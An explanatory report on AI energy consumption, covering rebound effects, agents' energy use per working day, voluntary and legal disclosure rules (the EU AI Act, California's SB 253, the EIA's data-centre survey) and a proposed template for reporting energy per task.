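In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power made new uses worthwhile. Economists call this a rebound effect, and it raises total consumption only when use grows faster than efficiency. If the energy per query falls to a third, total energy falls by a third when people send twice as many queries and rises by a third when they send four times as many.

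When AI costs less, people can ask more questions, choose a larger model or let an agent work for longer. Ostrovsky says that efficiency gains have made a given level of capability much cheaper, but that larger models and the customers they attract have outweighed the savings. ChatGPT grew from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, so energy per user would have had to fall 20-fold to keep total energy use level.

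Not all of this growth is a rebound. Many people started using ChatGPT because it became more useful or because they heard about it, and might have done so without any efficiency gain. Jegham and colleagues say total use grows much faster as efficiency improves, but they don't estimate how much of that growth the lower cost caused. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running a model, so saving electricity alone hardly changes the price. Getting more answers from the same chip lowers the price more because it also saves on hardware.

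Earlier data centre growth shows that total energy use can rise even when efficiency gains offset most of the effect of growing workloads. According to Rottenberg and colleagues, data centre workloads grew by 340% from 2015 to 2022, while energy use grew by 20% to 70%. Energy per workload therefore fell by roughly 60% to 70%.

When power is scarce, the rebound effect can cancel almost all the electricity savings from a more efficient model. If a company can't get a larger grid connection and has customers waiting, it will use the more efficient model to serve more of them from the same site. The energy per query falls, but the site's electricity use stays the same. Ostrovsky describes grid connections as a bottleneck for AI companies, so this may already be common.

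### If agents do a day's work

Human attention limits how much electricity chat can use. If a billion people each sent ten messages a day at 0.3 Wh per message, the messages would use about 1.1 TWh a year. An agent can make thousands of model calls while its user does something else, so a forecast of agents' energy use needs a unit other than energy per message, such as the energy for a day's work.

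Hausfather's logs cover eight weeks of work with a coding agent, which used an estimated 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330. Over 40 working days, that averages 4.3 kWh a day, about as much as 14,000 chat queries. The table uses this rate as a rough starting point and applies it to larger numbers of people who work 250 days a year.

| People using agents as heavily | Electricity in a year | Range | Average power |
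|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 11 TWh | 4 to 21 TWh | 1.2 gigawatts |
| 100 million | 106 TWh | 44 to 206 TWh | 12 gigawatts |
| 1 billion | 1,060 TWh | 440 to 2,060 TWh | 121 gigawatts |

A billion such users would need electricity equal to almost 4% of the world's consumption, more than twice what all data centres used in 2024. Ostrovsky says that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if present trends continue. That forecast makes little sense for chat but is plausible for agents used on the scale of a workforce.

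The range in the table covers only the uncertainty in converting Hausfather's tokens into energy. A calculation from prices suggests that the true figure could be higher still. The ten-million-token job priced earlier costs $8.32 on GPT-6.2 Astra. If 23% of that price covers running the model, electricity is a tenth of the running cost, and power costs 6 cents per kWh, the job uses about 3.2 kWh, five times Hausfather's 600 Wh for a session of the same size. These three assumptions are rough, but if Hausfather's figure is too low by this much, correcting it would raise every total in the table fivefold.

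The amount of work an agent does for that energy is just as uncertain. Hausfather supervised his agent, so its 4.3 kWh was in addition to a person's working day, and nobody measured how many days of human work it replaced. If the agent did two days' work in one, each day of human work took half as much energy. Harder jobs could need more tokens because the agent has to read more background, check its work and start again after mistakes. If the energy per token halved every year for three years, a job that needed eight times as many tokens would use as much energy as before.

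Electricity prices would barely slow this growth. At 10 cents per kWh, the electricity for Hausfather's daily use costs about 43 cents, as much as ten seconds of an engineer's time at $150 an hour. If agents can do the work reliably, companies will want to run them even at several times that price. The supply of chips, power stations and grid connections would then limit growth, and a forecast would have to start from how fast companies can build them.

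## What a usable figure should report

People often misuse per-task figures because the publisher didn't say what the figures cover. Standards bodies, researchers and governments have proposed reporting rules. The voluntary rules come closest to describing a single task, while the legal requirements mostly apply to a training run, a company or a building.

### Voluntary rules for energy and carbon

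The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) lists 13 efforts to measure or report the resources AI uses. Some only prepare for a standard, such as TR 20226, a technical report in which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC survey possible metrics. P7100, from the engineers' association IEEE, covers energy, water, carbon, materials and computing efficiency. It includes a way to separate AI work from other computing on shared machines, which would help explain data-centre totals that mix the two.

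The Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity specification for AI divides carbon emissions by a unit of work. It covers training and inference, and includes emissions from making the hardware. The result depends heavily on the unit. For the earlier agent that answered 1,200 queries and repaired 200 bugs, dividing the same total emissions by repairs instead of queries would give a figure six times as high.

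The G7 lists Google's method as a possible basis for future standards. If every company used Google's boundary, their figures would cover the same equipment, but readers would still need to know how long the answers were.

AI Energy Score recalibrates its star labels with each leaderboard update, so a model can lose a star without using more energy. A label without a date is therefore ambiguous. The stars cover only inference. According to the project, training energy is easier to calculate but hard to verify, because outsiders often have to trust the developer's data. Salesforce uses the project's method to report energy and carbon for training and inference in the published descriptions of some of its models. Engineers who measure their own systems can record the energy of a single AI task in BoAmps, an open reporting format.

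Yang and Armour's proposal would best inform a buyer choosing between models. They want developers to publish each benchmark score with the measured energy, how the server handled requests and the output limit. They also keep score and energy separate, because a ratio of the two can favour a model that uses little energy but gets little right. In an invented case, a model that scores 20 and uses 10 Wh earns two points per watt-hour, while one that scores 80 and uses 100 Wh earns 0.8.

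Anyone reporting an average should specify which kind it is. Yang and Armour combine their seven benchmarks with a geometric mean, which stops the most energy-intensive test from dominating. But multiplying a geometric mean by the number of tests doesn't generally give the total energy used. If one benchmark uses 10 Wh and another 1,000 Wh, their geometric mean is 100 Wh. Doubling that gives 200 Wh, but the two tests used 1,010 Wh.

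### Publishing the score with the bill

ARC Prize lists the cost per puzzle beside each model's score, so readers can calculate the cost per solved puzzle. The cost is less reliable when a model has no price and one must be assumed, as with the o3 preview. But ARC Prize had published o3's token counts, so anyone could redo the calculation when the assumed price changed.

One score and one cost are sometimes enough. In its review of ways to measure agents, METR says a raw score is fine if extra spending hardly changes it. If the score keeps rising, a report needs to show how it changes with spending. METR adds that telling an agent its budget may change how it works, so the report should state whether the tester did so. Results from one long run, checked at several points, may also differ from those of separate runs with different budgets.

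A cost per success can also leave out the value of reliability. METR points out that raising the success rate from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. A company that can't check every answer might sensibly pay much more per success for a model that never fails, so the company needs to know the success rate as well as the cost.

### What the EU asks developers to document

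Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*). Developers that don't know this figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. The wording leaves unclear whether the figure covers training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or inference. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal analysis, treats these as distinct stages.

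In practice, developers can follow a Code of Practice that interprets the requirement narrowly. Its *Model Documentation Form* covers training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference, it covers only the hardware used and the number of arithmetic operations in a stated test, such as generating 100,000 tokens, not the energy used.

The number of operations would still be useful. If a developer reported 2 × 10^16 operations for 100,000 tokens, the model would use about 100 billion parameters per token, a number Epoch AI had to guess for GPT-4o. With Epoch AI's assumptions about an H100's speed and power, the test would use about 59 Wh, or 0.3 Wh per 500 tokens. At half that speed and the same power, it would use twice as much energy. The form doesn't cover how busy the chips were, so even a regulator with the completed form couldn't tell which figure was right.

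The public doesn't normally see any of this. The form reserves training energy and inference operations for the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. According to Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, authorities receive the information only after the AI Office requests it and states the legal basis and purpose of the request, and they must keep it confidential. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing the information. Most open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

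The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

A developer can avoid giving even the training figure by entering "N/A" if a chip or computing supplier hasn't provided information critical for an estimate, although the developer must say what is missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU's ombudsman that this exemption violates the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Commission had told him that it could only judge the Code as a whole (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act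 implementation*).

Lagodinsky has a strong case because the Act already says what to do when energy use is unknown. The form also asks developers for the number of chip-days they used, and part of its example is 200,000 H100-days, or about 5 GWh at 1,050 watts per chip. A developer that can report its chip-days can therefore at least roughly estimate its energy use. The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed her inquiry on 8 October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) announced the result, but her encouragement doesn't by itself remove the exemption.

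Later rules may cover inference. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that standards bodies have not yet delivered the energy standards the Commission requested. For general-purpose models, the passage of the Act quoted by the French regulator Arcep (2025) asks for standards only on "energy-efficient development". But Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission is studying how to measure energy in both training and use, and is considering a public energy and emissions label.

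### Company and site totals

California's law SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The first reports were due on 10 November 2026 and cover emissions from a company's own sources (Scope 1) and from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys (Scope 2).

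The day before the deadline, a federal appeals court declined to block those two requirements. But it held that the rules on other indirect emissions (Scope 3), such as those of suppliers, probably violate the constitutional right to free speech. Those rules were due to start in 2027 and are now on hold.

Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI’s impact on climate change* (2026) says that about 2,500 companies, including the big AI companies, must report, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had not published carbon reports before. But the court's decision may leave a large gap in these reports. When a developer rents computers in another company's data centre, their electricity will often count as the owner's Scope 2 and the developer's Scope 3, so a developer that rents most of its chips could leave out most of the electricity its models use.

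A complete company total can still set an upper limit on the mean energy per query. Suppose a developer reports 1 million tonnes of Scope 2 emissions, calculated from the average emissions of its local grids, at 350 g per kilowatt-hour. That implies it used about 2.9 TWh of electricity. If it answered 2.5 billion queries a day, the mean can't have been above 3.1 Wh per query, even if none of the electricity went to training. That would rule out an estimate like the 18.9 Wh per ChatGPT prompt implied by BestBrokers' total, but it wouldn't show whether the true mean was 0.3 or 2 Wh. The check doesn't work if the company reports only market-based emissions, because clean-power contracts can reduce those to almost nothing.

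On 27 November 2026, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed a yearly site-by-site survey of data centres designed for at least one megawatt of computing equipment. That is enough for about 79 eight-GPU servers drawing 12.7 kilowatts each. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 responses a year and would publish only combined totals.

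The proposal, open for comment until 26 January 2027, doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer. In March, EIA (2026) launched three voluntary trials, whose topics included energy sources, electricity consumption and servers. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that Congress also passed an act on 1 December directing the agency to include computing sites in one of its existing surveys.

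Converting a site's electricity use into energy per task requires knowing what the site used the electricity for. Suppose a site uses 100 GWh in a year, of which 40 GWh goes to training, 30 GWh to ordinary websites and 30 GWh to 100 billion chatbot queries. The queries use 0.3 Wh each, but dividing the whole site's electricity by the number of queries gives 1 Wh.

Measured site totals would be a much better check on national estimates, which still rest largely on modelling. If the survey records computing load separately from the building's total, it could also show whether typical PUE assumptions are right. To show how much electricity AI uses, it would have to ask operators to separate AI from other work. The EU's planned rating scheme, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), also applies to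 whole data centres.

### A reporting template

The template below combines the most useful parts of these rules, with entries for Google's energy figure of 0.24 Wh and ARC Prize's current cost estimate of $4,600 per puzzle for o3's high-compute run.

| What to report | Gemini, 0.24 Wh | o3, $4,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and success rule | One text prompt; no success rule | One puzzle, with 87.5% solved; $5,200 per solved puzzle |
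| Workload and token distribution | Prompts to the Gemini app; token counts **not disclosed** | 100 private puzzles; mean of 57 million tokens; spread **not disclosed** |
| Model and reasoning setting | **Not disclosed** | o3 preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle |
| Hardware and load | Google's own chips under real load; chip versions and batch sizes **not disclosed** | **Not disclosed** |
| Boundary | Chips, hosts, idle machines and building | Tokens multiplied by an API price |
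| Mean, median and upper percentiles | Average for the model that served the median prompt; overall mean and percentiles **not disclosed** | Mean only; median and percentiles **not disclosed** |
| Training | Left out | Any share included in the price **not disclosed** |
| Price basis and date | No price; measured in May 2025 | o3-pro's price, applied in December 2025 to a December 2024 test |
| Uncertainty | **Not disclosed** | No range given; earlier assumed prices gave $3,400 and $34,000 |

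Google's figure covers the equipment well but includes little detail about the tasks. Adding the mean would improve it most. For o3, the tasks are much better documented than the cost.

A complete energy report could be short, as in this invented example: "In October 2026, this model used a mean of 1.2 Wh per question on a public test, at medium reasoning effort, and got 80% right. The median was 0.4 Wh and the 95th percentile was 5 Wh. Answers averaged 900 tokens, with a median of 300 and a 95th percentile of 3,500. We ran it on eight H100s at half load and counted the energy used by the whole building but not by training. The mean could be 15% higher or lower." A reader could calculate from this that the model used a mean of 1.5 Wh per correct answer.

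### Which errors the rules would have prevented

| Error | Information that would have prevented it | Rule that asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Using one-at-a-time tests to estimate a busy service's energy | Server load | Yang and Armour's proposal |
| Multiplying Google's "median" by all Gemini prompts | Mean energy per prompt | None of these |
| Treating $34,000 as what OpenAI spent on a puzzle | Price basis and date | None of these |
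| Overestimating the computing used to train Claude | Training operations | EU form, for authorities only |
| Comparing Gemini's cooling water with Le Chat's life-cycle water | A shared boundary | Life-cycle standards such as ITU-T L.1801 |

None of the three legal regimes would have prevented these public errors. The EU form comes closest, but the journalists and researchers who overestimated the figures for Claude's training couldn't have seen it.

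Disclosing the conditions behind a figure doesn't help if people leave them out when they repeat it, as many commentators did with DeepSeek's $5.6 million. A template can make such omissions easier to notice, but only if the figure and its conditions appear together.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies can reasonably say that some of this information is a trade secret. Exact parameter counts could help a rival, and the mean energy per prompt could reveal a service's traffic to anyone who knows its total electricity use. But a company could publish ranges instead. On the EU form, the AI Office already gets the exact parameter count, while other recipients get a band such as 100 to 500 billion. A range of 0.2 to 0.5 Wh for a typical prompt would hide the exact figure while still ruling out 3 Wh. A company could also say that its mean is three to five times its median, without revealing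 either.

An outside firm could review the confidential data behind a range, as other firms have done for Alphabet's energy totals and Mistral's life-cycle study. Confidentiality is a weaker reason to withhold a model's energy use on a public test, because the result needn't reveal how many customers the company has or what they ask.

In the United States, a requirement to report per-task figures could also face a free-speech challenge. The California ruling shows that some emissions reporting requirements can survive one, at least at this stage of the case, but the court did not consider per-task figures.

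Companies can also game any published measure, for example by reporting only their most efficient data centres or sending test questions to a small model. A standard workload with fixed questions and a stated output limit makes this harder, especially if the tester keeps some of the questions private, as ARC Prize does. Publishing the model's score beside its energy use helps readers spot a model that saves energy by giving short, wrong answers. Companies should also report a figure from their live service, because a developer can tune a model for a known test without improving it for customers.

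Figures go out of date quickly, so they should be dated and updated, but they are still worth publishing. The EU Code calls for developers to keep their documentation current and to retain old versions until ten years after a model's release. A public archive of figures kept the same way would let readers see whether a newer figure differs because the model improved or because the method changed. Comparisons between models can also stay valid after the numbers go out of date, since Yang and Armour found that models ranked in almost the same order on different chips.

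Opponents of California's climate laws said they would impose massive costs on businesses (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The EIA's estimate for its own survey is modest, at about 8.7 hours and $830 per response. Per-task reporting would take more work, because a company would have to match power readings to models and requests. Google has shown that a large provider can do this. A small developer could run a standard test instead, and a rule could exempt companies below a certain size, as California's does.

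The objection about false precision also applies to some of the rules. The EU form requires training energy to two significant figures, even when it is an estimate, and has no line for uncertainty. A developer who thinks a training run used between 50 and 200 GWh might enter 1.0 × 10^5 MWh, which looks accurate to within about 5%. The form should require the range as well. Hausfather gave a range for his coding agent, so anyone who scales up his number can scale up the range too.
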